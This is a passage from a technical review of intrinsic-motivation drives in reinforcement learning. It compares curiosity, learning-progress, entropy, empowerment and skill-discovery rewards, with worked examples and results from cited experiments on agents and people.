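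The agent oscillated between two rooms because of an unintended "noisy TV", a source of randomness in the game. The version of the game used sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so an agent at the boundary between the rooms couldn't know whether one more step would take it across.

RND was less robust in later tests that also varied the noise. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried the television through a maze and could watch it at any time. Watching the television earned the highest RND rewards, and the agent with RND did no better than an agent with no curiosity reward. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) gave one room of a maze an extra coordinate that varied randomly and outside the agent's control. The success rate fell by only about 11% for RND and 8% for a method that pursues a single goal, but the RND agent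 spent two to four times as long in the noisy room.

The same experiment shows that state coverage can be a misleading measure of exploration. RND covered 91% of the maze's 371 possible states and the other method covered 36%, but many of the 371 states differed only in the value of the random coordinate, so visiting them taught the agent nothing about the maze.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) still use ICM in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*. They describe rewards of this kind as self-regulating, because prediction errors fall as the agent revisits the same states. In our room, the errors fall this way for the lever but not for the screen. Their version also discards every error below the average of the current batch, which would remove the lever's reward and keep the screen's. They correct for unhelpful curiosity by learning how strongly to weight it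 in each state from the extrinsic rewards that follow, but a reward-free agent has no extrinsic rewards to learn from.

### People and the random images

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the long-standing belief that people are not prone to the noisy TV problem. Participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking one of three discs at each image. Six images formed a path to the goals, two were traps that led back to the start, and 50 made up a random region. One disc on the fourth image of the path led to a random image in that region. In that region, one disc always led back to the path and the other two led to another random image.

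Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers made all except one practically impossible to reach. Participants who could reach only the 2-franc goal had a good reason to look for something better, while those who could reach only the 4-franc goal had no better goal to find.

Among the 57 participants analyzed, the 2-franc group kept exploring the random region, and their searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. An ideal agent that wanted only information would have lost interest. Even some people in the 4-franc group spent time there. Confusion doesn't seem to explain this, since 30 of the 57 could later draw the entire path correctly.

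The researchers then fitted learning models with different intrinsic rewards to the choices. A reward for novelty fitted best and one for information gain came second, ahead of surprise, the counterpart of prediction error. In their supplementary materials, Modirshanechi and colleagues define novelty as

$$r = -\log p(s')$$

where $p(s')$ is the estimated frequency with which the person has met image $s'$ so far. With 50 images in the random region, each of them stays rare for a long time. The model also lets old encounters fade from the count, to allow for forgetting, so an image can become novel again.

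These people behaved more like agents with RND or a visit count than like Schmidhuber's original agent. They were also looking for money, and the researchers leave open whether people explore the same way without a reward. The researchers regard their model, which has 27 parameters in its novelty version, as a summary of people's choices, not an established account of how people think.

The result weakens one argument against artificial curiosity. Mice work for variable lights and sounds, and people return to random images, so an attraction to unpredictable things doesn't by itself make an agent unlike an animal. But the agent at the screen never leaves, whereas 61 of the 63 people who took part reached a goal all five times.

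### A reward that changes as the agent learns

The second failure can occur even in a world without noise. If the agent learns to visit a room because it is surprising, the visits make the room less surprising. The policy is then adapted to a reward that no longer exists. The agent shifts to another room, and the same thing happens there. As Burda and colleagues put it in their large-scale study, what is new "becomes old and boring with time", so some change in the reward is unavoidable.

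*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) describes two problems that arise when the reward keeps changing. The agent needs more data to estimate the value of an action. Its estimates also retain past bonuses, so it may go back for a bonus that is no longer there.

In ICM the reward changes because both the forward model and the encoder are still learning. Burda and colleagues gave some of their agents a frozen random encoder, which removed the encoder as a source of change. RND freezes the whole target network, but its reward still changes because the predictor learns. So a fixed component is not enough to keep a drive stable.

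An agent driven by curiosity can perform worse with further training when the reward has almost gone. Pathak and colleagues saw this in the video game *Super Mario Bros.* They trained an agent on the first level with curiosity as its only reward and then moved it to other levels. On the third level, the unchanged policy covered an average distance of 319. After further training there, still with curiosity alone, the average fell to 98, and the share of runs that got past a distance of 200 fell from 50% to 1.5%.

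Their explanation is that the agent reached a point it couldn't pass. It already knew everything before that point, so it received almost no reward, and the policy "slowly degenerates". They compare this to boredom. This decline fits the definition of drift well, since the third level did not change during the extra training. Further training is not always harmful, though. On the second level, the same amount raised the average from the unchanged policy's 32 to 466.

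RND agents show a milder version of this problem. With no access to the game's score, Burda and colleagues' agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and found 21 in one run. They also learned to pick up objects and open doors, which earns points, but their scores did not stay high because they had no reason to repeat these actions once the actions had become routine.

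The RND reward could disappear if the predictor learned to copy the target network everywhere, including on observations the agent has never met, because nothing would then count as new. Burda and colleagues argue from the digit test that ordinary training doesn't generalise that far. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) nevertheless lists this disappearance as one of RND's two serious drawbacks, along with the random network's need for a suitable starting point. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the fixed target with random samples from a normal distribution, which makes the bonus more consistent and its convergence easier to analyse.

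Some researchers want rewards to fade. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes that an agent should choose goals where it expects to do better than predicted. Once the agent has mastered a goal, that goal loses its appeal and the agent moves on to the next. This works as long as another goal is within reach, which was not the case for Mario at the obstacle.

### Forgetting a promising frontier

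A fading reward can also make an agent abandon a place before it has finished exploring it. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues described this in 2019 and called it detachment. For example, an agent in a building with two long wings might explore half of the left wing before a few chance turns lead it into the right wing, where everything is new. Its policy then adapts to the right wing, and it gradually stops going left.

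When the right wing has become familiar, the unexplored half of the left wing would still earn the agent a high reward. But it lies behind rooms the agent has visited many times, which now offer almost no reward to lead it back, and the policy no longer contains the route. The agent may then act as though it had seen the entire building. Ecoffet and colleagues addressed this by keeping an archive of promising places and having the agent return to one of them before exploring further.

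### Letting the agent see the count

The repair that Creus Castanyer and colleagues proposed, which lets the agent see its own visit counts, also works for some other bonuses. They call the general method SOFE (Stationary Objectives for Exploration). The agent receives

$$\hat{s}_t = (o_t, c_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the ordinary observation and $c_t$ is the full set of statistics behind the bonus. For a visit-count bonus, $c_t$ is the table of counts for all the places.

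The repair works well in mazes. In one maze, the agent received an extrinsic reward only after a sequence of 75 coordinated actions. PPO and two related learners got close to the best possible score only when they could see the counts. One of these learners had a memory and could in principle have kept its own count, but it still did better when given one. Agents trained with E3B, a more elaborate bonus that extends counting to camera images, needed the repair to reach the goal consistently in a set of randomly generated mazes.

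The results are more mixed in DeepSea, a grid task that gets harder as the grid grows. The researchers compared SOFE with DeRL, an earlier remedy that trains one policy to explore and another to collect the task's reward. The table gives average scores, with a maximum of about 1. DQN learns the value of each action, while PPO and A2C adjust the policy directly.

| Method | Size 10 | Size 14 | Size 20 | Size 24 | Size 30 |
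| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeRL, best of three learners | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| SOFE with DQN | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| SOFE with PPO | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| SOFE with A2C | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

SOFE clearly leads at sizes 20 and 30, but only with DQN. With PPO, which the zebrafish and fruit fly studies use, SOFE mostly fails from size 20 upwards. A stationary reward therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to maximise it.

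The repair also requires statistics that are small enough to show to the agent. Creus Castanyer and colleagues identify such statistics for visit counts, E3B and a bonus that encourages an even spread over states. They offer no short summary for ICM and RND, where the changing quantity is all the weights of a neural network.

Even where the repair works, the reward still runs out. If the counts cover the agent's whole life, they only rise, so the agent never enters the same room with the same counts twice. Its rewards keep shrinking even though the rule that sets them is stationary.

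If the counts reset every episode, the situations do recur. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for its first visit to each room in an episode and nothing for later visits. In an unchanging maze, its best policy is a complete tour, which it can repeat every episode for the same reward. The reward is stationary, the policy converges and the behaviour recurs, but the agent learns nothing new about the maze after the first complete tour.

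## Do rewards for learning progress last?

With practice the agent gets better at predicting the lever but not the screen. A reward based on prediction error doesn't account for this difference. Several other drives reward improvement in prediction, or an estimate of how much improvement is still possible. They are a good answer to the noisy TV problem, at least in principle, but their reward shrinks as the agent learns.

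### Estimating what the agent can still learn

Schmidhuber's second paper of 1991 proposed rewarding improvement, and in 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner developed the idea for robots. The basic form of a learning-progress reward is

$$r_t = L(\theta_{\text{old}}) - L(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

where $L$ is the world model's prediction error, $\theta_{\text{new}}$ stands for the model's present weights and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for earlier ones. Recent improvement serves as an estimate of the improvement to come.

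How old should the old model be? Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, compare two answers. δ-Progress uses the model from δ updates ago. The agent has to store every version in between, so a δ above 3 was impractical with deep networks, and over so few updates the two models barely differ. Their own γ-Progress stores a single old model and moves it slightly towards the new one at each update:

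$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.9995, so each update closes 0.05% of the gap between the two sets of weights. If the new model stops changing, the gap halves about every 1,386 updates, and less than 1% of it remains after 10,000. The reward therefore lasts longer than with δ-Progress, but it still runs out when the old model catches up. (3M-Progress prevents this by freezing the old model.)

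Ensemble disagreement doesn't look at the past at all. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train several world models, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\| f_k(s_t, a_t) - \bar{f}(s_t, a_t) \right\|^2$$

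Here $f_k$ is the prediction of model $k$, $\bar{f}$ is the average prediction and $K$ is the number of models. The models' predictions differ where data are scarce and should converge on the average outcome where data are plentiful, even if the outcome is random. The formula doesn't use the next observation, so an agent can score an action before trying it.

For both the lever and the screen, suppose progress is measured with one predictor that starts at 0.5, and disagreement with two others that start at 0.3 and 0.7. By the middle stage, each predictor has moved 80% of the way to the best answer, which is 1 for the lever and 0.5 for the screen.

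| Stage | Progress at the lever | Progress at the screen | Disagreement at the lever | Disagreement at the screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | – | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Partly learned | 0.24 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Fully learned | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later visits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent makes no progress on the screen here only because its predictor started at the right answer. If the predictor had started at 0.9, its expected error would have been 0.41, and the agent would have earned a total reward of 0.16 for learning to predict 0.5. So the screen can be rewarding until the agent knows the odds. Disagreement is the same for both objects at every stage, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the lever or to stay at the screen.

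Bayesian information gain treats the agent's knowledge as a set of probabilities over possible worlds $\theta$. It rewards an observation according to how far it shifts them:

$$r_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid h_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\theta \mid h_t)\big)$$

where $h_t$ is the agent's history so far. The agent can calculate this only after it has seen the outcome. Caron and colleagues therefore use the gain that the agent should expect from an action:

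$$\mathrm{EIG} = H\big[\text{average prediction}\big] - \text{average of } H\big[\text{each world's prediction}\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what will happen next, and the second is the part that would remain if the agent knew which world it was in.

Suppose the agent thinks each object is equally likely to show 1 every time or to behave like a fair coin. It then expects a 1 with probability 0.75, and this prediction has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The two possible behaviors have entropies of 0 and 1 bit, which average 0.5. Trying either object should therefore yield 0.31 bits of information. Once the agent knows which object is which, the expected gain is zero for both, because the calculation is $0 - 0$ for the lever and $1 - 1$ for the screen. Caron and colleagues show that for an ensemble of models that predict probabilities,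 expected information gain is a measure of disagreement among the models.

### How well this works with real noise

Pathak and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to test disagreement between models. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s however many examples the models saw, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both digits.

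They also tested a disagreement drive on a real robot arm. After 700 training interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm driven by prediction error. The gap between the two drives may partly reflect how they were trained, since the disagreement policy learned directly from the gradient of its reward and the prediction-error policy learned by trial and error.

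Kim and colleagues got a much worse result for disagreement. Their agent stood in the middle of a virtual room and turned to look at one quadrant at a time. In the mixed room, the quadrants held a still sphere, one that moved back and forth, one that moved randomly, and one or two that behaved like animals or people, such as by chasing or playing peekaboo. In the noisy room, three quadrants held spheres that moved randomly. The researchers repeated this with eight kinds of lifelike behaviour. The table gives average final accuracy relative to an agent that turned at random, which scores 1, and the number of cases in which a drive failed.

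| Drive | Mixed room | Noisy room | Fixated on noise | Indifferent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| δ-Progress | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Kim and colleagues report that their three-model ensemble never settled on a single prediction for the random movers. The argument for rewarding disagreement holds only once all the models have converged, and they may remain unconverged for most of an agent's training. The γ-Progress result is also limited because the agent received exact object positions instead of camera images and the researchers told it which objects moved together.

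In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) adapt learning progress to images. They train a second network to predict the world model's error before its last update, and the reward is that prediction minus the present error, both on a logarithmic scale. They prove that this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, provided that observation noise is Gaussian and constant and some further conditions hold. Without the second network's averaging, the reward can be negative while the agent is learning. Their agent explored more states in a noisy 3D maze and scored higher in noisy Atari games than agents with competing drives.

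The logarithm can give large rewards for improvements that are too small to matter. Reducing the error from 0.25 to 0.01 gives a reward of 3.2, but reducing it further from 0.01 to 0.0001 gives 4.6. A perfectly predictable lever could therefore stay rewarding for some time after the agent has, for practical purposes, mastered it.

### A limited supply of reward

Suppose the agent always measures its error over the same set of situations. Its progress rewards then add up to

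$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (L_{t-1} - L_t) = L_0 - L_T \le L_0$$

The intermediate terms cancel, and error can't be negative, so the total can't exceed the initial error. The total reward available from the lever is 0.25, whether the agent runs for a hundred steps or a million. Information gain has a similar limit, because on average an agent can't gain more information than it lacked at the start. In the example with two possible worlds, the limit is 1 bit per object.

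This limit is easy to see in the test environment of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells each always show their own fixed pattern of 200 pixels, and the rest show a new random pattern at every visit. Once an agent has learned the 450 fixed patterns, it has nothing left to learn in the grid.

The proof by Caron and colleagues that information gain fades has two main conditions. The agent's initial beliefs must give some probability to worlds very close to the real one, and the data must be able to distinguish the real world from the alternatives. For smooth dynamics and a suitable model, they also give the rate at which the bonus shrinks after $n$ observations:

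$$n^{-1/(2 + d/\alpha)}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of state and action together and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the dynamics are. Ignoring constants, with $\alpha = 2$ and two dimensions the bonus falls to a tenth after 1,000 observations. With ten dimensions it takes 10 million. The bonus can thus last a long time in a complicated body, but this only delays the end.

They tested this on a noisy version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Under a random policy, expected information gain approached zero, while prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off well above zero. When the agent planned ahead to maximise its bonus, it solved the task within 1,000 steps in 35 of 40 runs with information gain as the bonus, and in 18 of 40 with predictive entropy.

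Caron and colleagues also prove that, as the bonus fades, the value of each policy converges to its value for the task alone. If the agent has no task, that value is zero for every policy, so the reward no longer gives the agent a reason to swim rather than rest or twitch.

The agent's next actions depend on details that have little to do with curiosity, such as the last policy it learned and the errors in its reward estimates. Rescaling the reward can make those errors matter more. *InDRiVE* (2025), which uses ensemble disagreement to pretrain a driving agent without task rewards, subtracts a running average from its intrinsic signal and divides by a running standard deviation. This keeps the signal at a useful size during training. But if the true signal disappeared and only estimation noise remained, the same rescaling would amplify the noise.

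The γ-Progress agents show the start of this decline. They looked at the lifelike spheres a lot early in training, then looked at them less as their predictions became accurate. This is efficient for building a world model, but it means their most distinctive behaviour was temporary.

### Do people follow learning progress?

Psychologists have taken up the idea too. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) traces the learning-progress account of human curiosity to artificial intelligence and robotics. In the most detailed test, *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues had 382 people play an online guessing game. On each trial a participant chose one of four families of monsters, guessed which of two foods a member of that family liked, and learned the answer.

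In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the food. The second also had an irrelevant feature. In the third, the food depended on two features together, and in the fourth it was random. After 15 compulsory trials with each family, participants had 250 trials to use as they liked. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

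| Share of free trials | Told to learn | No goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature plus an irrelevant one | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Many people challenged themselves without being asked. In the group with no goal, 120 of the 186 people mastered at least two families, and 52 mastered all three learnable ones. In the group that expected a test, 146 of the 196 mastered at least two, and 88 mastered all three. When Ten and colleagues fitted models to people's choices, the models that included learning progress did best. People also used their current success rate, mainly to avoid tasks that were too easy.

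So learning progress is only part of the explanation. Participants told to learn spent more time on the random family than on any other, which a drive for progress should have prevented. They may have taken their low scores as a sign that they had a lot left to learn.

Other experiments point to a similar mixture. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that adults stayed longer in an environment when they were making more progress there, but that novelty also influenced where they went next. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024) reports that 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game about hiding characters also preferred activities that offered more novelty and more progress.

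None of this shows what people do when they stop making progress. Participants in the monster game had to complete all 250 trials, so even someone who had mastered everything had to keep choosing.

### A world that never runs out

Rewards for learning progress can last indefinitely if the world keeps changing. Defenders of these rewards can argue that only toy worlds have a finite amount to learn. A child doesn't learn everything about a city, and the city changes. Suppose changes in the world add an average of $c$ units of learnable error per step. The total reward over $T$ steps is then $L_0 + cT - L_T$. If the agent learns fast enough to keep the remaining error $L_T$ bounded, its average reward approaches $c$. The long-run reward therefore depends on how fast the world changes, and the same agent would still run out of reward in an unchanging home. Its behaviour will also follow the changes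 wherever they occur.

Agents that choose their own goals are a good test, because they can have millions of goals. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to act in Little-Zoo, a text-based world. To achieve the goal "grow lion", for example, the agent has to water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore and feed the grown herbivore to the baby lion, which takes at least ten actions. Instructions and objects combine into about 20 million goals, and the researchers trained the model on 25,000 of them. Of these, 80% were impossible (because there was no water, for instance), and about one in a thousand involved growing a carnivore.

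The agent learns to predict its own probability of success $C_t(g)$ at each goal $g$, and it estimates progress by comparing that prediction with an earlier one:

$$\mathrm{ALP}(g) = \left| C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g) \right|$$

Because the predictor is also a language model, practice at growing a carrot changes its estimate for growing a tomato. After an initial period, the agent chooses 80% of its goals in proportion to this score and 20% at random. Only the choice of goals is intrinsic, because the policy learns from the environment's success or failure signal.

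With 500,000 episodes of practice, the agent reached a success rate of at least 90% in all four categories of possible goal: grasping objects, growing plants, growing herbivores and growing carnivores. No other method did this without experts grouping the goals in advance. Learning progress is an effective guide while the agent can still improve.

But in one training run, after 50,000 episodes, the agent could grasp objects and grow plants but had not yet learned to grow any kind of animal, and its estimated progress was zero for every goal. Choosing goals by estimated progress was therefore no better than choosing at random, and only about seven in every thousand random goals involved herbivores. The reward ran out long before the agent had learned everything it could, because the agent can measure progress only on goals where it has begun to succeed.

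Having many goals also doesn't guarantee a lasting supply of things to learn. Gaven and colleagues repeatedly replaced all the goals with unseen ones from the same categories. Late in training, the agent's success rate stayed high after a replacement because its skills carried over. For this agent, 20 million goals amounted to a handful of skills. The better an agent generalises, the sooner it runs out of things to learn in such a world.

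The absolute value in the formula is another possible source of reward. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the signed version may be suboptimal. If success at a task falls from 90% to 50%, signed progress is negative and discourages practice, while absolute progress is positive and encourages the agent to recover the skill. An agent with limited memory could therefore stay active forever by forgetting and relearning the same things, without increasing its knowledge.

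Some animals also keep going when there is nothing obviously new to learn. The mice in the labyrinth might still have been learning about it, but learning is a less likely explanation for the mice that kept working for lights and sounds they already knew how to produce.

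## Which drives keep paying once the world is familiar?

In an unchanging world, a drive can last only if it rewards something other than learning. Researchers have proposed drives that reward an agent for spreading its time evenly over the states it can reach, for having control over what happens next, or for having a set of clearly different skills. An agent that knows its world perfectly can still get all of these rewards. But even a reward that never runs out may keep changing, because the agent usually has to learn part of the rule that determines it.

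### Spreading time evenly

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, ask what an agent should learn when it has no reward. One natural aim is to make its visits to states as uniform as possible, which they measure by entropy:

$$H(d_\pi) = -\sum_s d_\pi(s) \log d_\pi(s)$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of its time that an agent with policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. The matching reward for a single step is $-\log d_\pi(s)$, which is large in rarely visited states. Suppose an agent spends 75% of its time in one room and 25% in another. With natural logarithms, the reward is 0.29 for a step in the first room and 1.39 for a step in the second. If the agent moved to the second room, the first would become the rarely visited one, and the agent would soon have to move back to get the larger reward.

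Hazan and colleagues avoid this swinging by building up a mixture of policies. In each round, their algorithm takes four steps:

1. It estimates how often the current mixture visits each state.
2. It sets a reward that is higher in rarer states.
3. It finds a policy that does well on that reward.
4. It adds the new policy to the mixture with a small weight.

The mixture provably gets as close as desired to the highest possible entropy if the estimates and the new policies are accurate enough.

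At the optimum, the agent spends half its time in each room and still receives a reward of 0.69 per step. The reward is the same in both rooms, so it gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another. If the estimate of $d_\pi$ stopped changing at that point, the agent could settle in one room without losing any reward. It keeps moving between the rooms only because settling in one would make the other rarer and therefore more rewarding. Steady behaviour under this drive therefore depends on the reward still being able to change.

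*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) presents a method for finding a policy with high long-run entropy without running each candidate policy to count its visits. The method provably converges under standard assumptions, and it worked well in deterministic grid worlds. Counting visits is impractical in large environments, so most methods estimate rarity from the distance between an observation and its nearest neighbours in memory. None of these methods protects an agent from noise, and an agent that seeks variety would still be attracted to a television with endless new pictures, as an RND agent would.

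### Having control

Empowerment is the amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what it will sense later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it for $n$ actions as

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1, \dots, a_n)} I(A_1, \dots, A_n;\, S_{t+n} \mid s_t = s)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much an observer could infer about the actions from the later sensor reading $S_{t+n}$. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so the result depends on the agent's body and surroundings, not on what it actually does. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

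In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. On an open grid, an agent that can stay put or move in four directions has five possible outcomes after one step, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, where two moves hit a wall, it has three, or 1.58 bits. A lever that reliably lights a lamp gives 1 bit, and a random screen gives none. A remote control with one button that picks a random channel gives at most 1 bit, however many channels there are, because the agent can only press it or not.

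This reward doesn't wear off, because a place gives the agent as much control on the thousandth visit as on the first. The reward is stationary once the agent knows the effects of its actions, but until then its estimate of its control keeps changing. Some variants also have the same problems as earlier drives. Of the four versions that Kutscher and colleagues tested in their virtual fly, one measures control under the current policy, so the reward changes whenever the policy does. Another rewards growth in estimated control, so the reward stops when the estimate stops growing.

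Empowerment's weakness is that it favours finding the place with the most options and staying there. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) tested it on a cart with a hinged pole. The agent held the pole near upright, where it has the most influence over the pole's next movement, and made constant small corrections. In a grid of rooms with food, it alternated between the middle of a room and the food. These agents are stable in most senses, but they explore very little. *From Curiosity to Competence* reports that exploration improved when an agent pursued both curiosity and empowerment.

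### Keeping many futures open

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose a different drive, the maximum occupancy principle. Their agent tries to make its future path of actions and states as varied as possible. The value of a state $s$ is

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right]$$

The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the action's result is. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, an agent that picks evenly among nine moves earns $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ at every step while alive. A dead agent has only one action available, so it earns 0.

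In an open space without dangers, the best policy is simply a random walk. The behaviour becomes more interesting when some actions lead to death, as the formula for the optimal policy makes clear:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\beta\, H(S' \mid s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]}{\alpha}\right)$$

The agent chooses an action more often if it leads to a more varied future. When the agent has plenty of energy, many actions are about equally good, so it wanders. When it is close to starving, only actions that lead to food allow a varied future, so it goes almost straight to food.

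In one simulation, a "mouse" had to lure a "cat" around an obstacle to reach food. The occupancy agent went clockwise and anticlockwise almost equally often, while an agent that earned a point for each step it stayed alive went clockwise 90% of the time. A four-legged robot rewarded only for action entropy learned to stay upright and walk around, and sometimes jumped or spun.

The occupancy reward depends on the policy and on the agent's knowledge of the environment, so it changes while either of them does. However, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that each state has only one optimal value and that their algorithm converges to it. After that, the reward and the policy are both fixed, but the agent keeps moving in varied ways without needing to learn anything more.

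Noise is a problem only if $\beta$ is above 0. One of the four rooms was noisy, so any action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring spot. Agents with a larger $\beta$ spent more time in that room, but far-sighted agents spent less, because it is hard for agents to reach food reliably when their actions have no predictable effect.

The principle needs no target behaviour, but the simulations contain fixed structure. The researchers chose the energy store, the food and the conditions that count as death, and they consider these critical for the more interesting behaviour. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the principle as reversing the usual account of motivation, so that food is a means of continuing to explore. Food can only have that role if running out of it ends exploration.

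Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also consider a variant with a prior over behaviour. They replace action entropy with a penalty for departing from a default policy. If the default picks evenly among the available actions $\mathcal{A}(s)$, the immediate reward becomes

$$H(A \mid s) - \ln |\mathcal{A}(s)|$$

For nine evenly chosen moves this is $\ln 9 - \ln 9 = 0$. With $\beta = 0$, zero is also the most the agent can get in any state, including death. It can get this by following the default policy, so the prior makes its behaviour steady by removing the drive to look for food or open space.

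### Learning skills that can be told apart

Skill discovery means learning a set of behaviours that lead to different states. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known method, DIAYN, for learning without extrinsic reward. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill label $z$ at random and keeps it until the episode ends. The policy receives this label along with each observation. A second network, the discriminator $q$, receives only the state and predicts which skill is active. The agent's reward is higher when $q$ assigns more probability to the correct skill.

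The full objective is

$$\mathcal{F} = I(S; Z) + H(A \mid S, Z)$$

The first term is the mutual information between states and skills, which is the difference between two entropies:

$$I(S; Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

$H(Z)$ is large when the agent uses all its skills equally. $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the skill that remains after seeing the state, so the agent should make this small. The other term of the objective, $H(A \mid S, Z)$, rewards random choice of actions within each skill. The reward for a step is

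$$r_t = \log q(z \mid s_t) - \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the fixed probability of drawing skill $z$. The learning algorithm handles the reward for random actions separately.

Suppose there are two rooms, left and right, and two skills, each with $p(z) = 1/2$. Skill 1 keeps the agent in the left room most of the time, skill 2 keeps it in the right room for the same share of the time, and the discriminator has learned these shares exactly.

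| Share of time in own room | Reward in own room | Reward in the other room | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 | (no visits) | 0.69 |

The average reward is the mutual information between room and skill. At first the rooms are equally good for both skills. If one skill happens to visit a room slightly more often than the other, the discriminator learns the difference, and its guesses then reward each skill for increasing it. Separating the skills improves both the discriminator's and the policy's objectives, so training does not reverse it. Once the skills are fully separate, each step gives a reward of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and this can continue indefinitely. With 50 skills, the maximum is $\ln 50 \approx 3.91$.

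The discriminator's weights change during training, so the reward changes too. But with a fixed set of states and fully separate skills, the discriminator has nothing left to learn, and the reward can settle at a nonzero value. In a world without noise, a curiosity reward based on prediction error disappears once there is nothing left to learn.

Eysenbach and colleagues show that two skills maximise $I(S; Z)$ on a grid if each wanders evenly through its own half. Two skills that stood still in opposite corners would score just as high. Only the reward for random actions favours wandering, and it may be too weak. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) notes that such methods often learn "static" skills that cover few states.

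A lasting reward also discourages the agent from going anywhere new. In our example, a step in the skill's own room earns 0.69, but a step in a third room that the discriminator wasn't trained on might earn about 0. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) calls this the objective's inherent pessimism. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) adds a bonus for states where several discriminators disagree. This should help the agent reach new places, but the bonus will fade as the discriminators learn, much like the disagreement between world models.

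The number of skills has a ceiling too. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) shows that maximising $I(S; Z)$ selects policies whose state visits are as far as possible from the average across all skills. Under a mild condition, there can be at most as many distinct skills as states, and any further skills are duplicates. An environment with ten states and four actions therefore allows at most ten distinct skills, although up to $4^{10}$ (about a million) different policies may each be best for some task.

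DIAYN also gives direct evidence that a fixed prior can prevent a collapse. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), learned $p(z)$, the distribution over skill labels, as well as the skills themselves. It sampled the more distinctive skills more often, and the extra training made them more distinctive still. When Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues trained both methods on a simulated two-legged "cheetah", VIC was soon using only a handful of skills. DIAYN kept training all of them because its $p(z)$ was fixed. This prior contains no knowledge of the environment.

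### Twenty drives in a virtual fly

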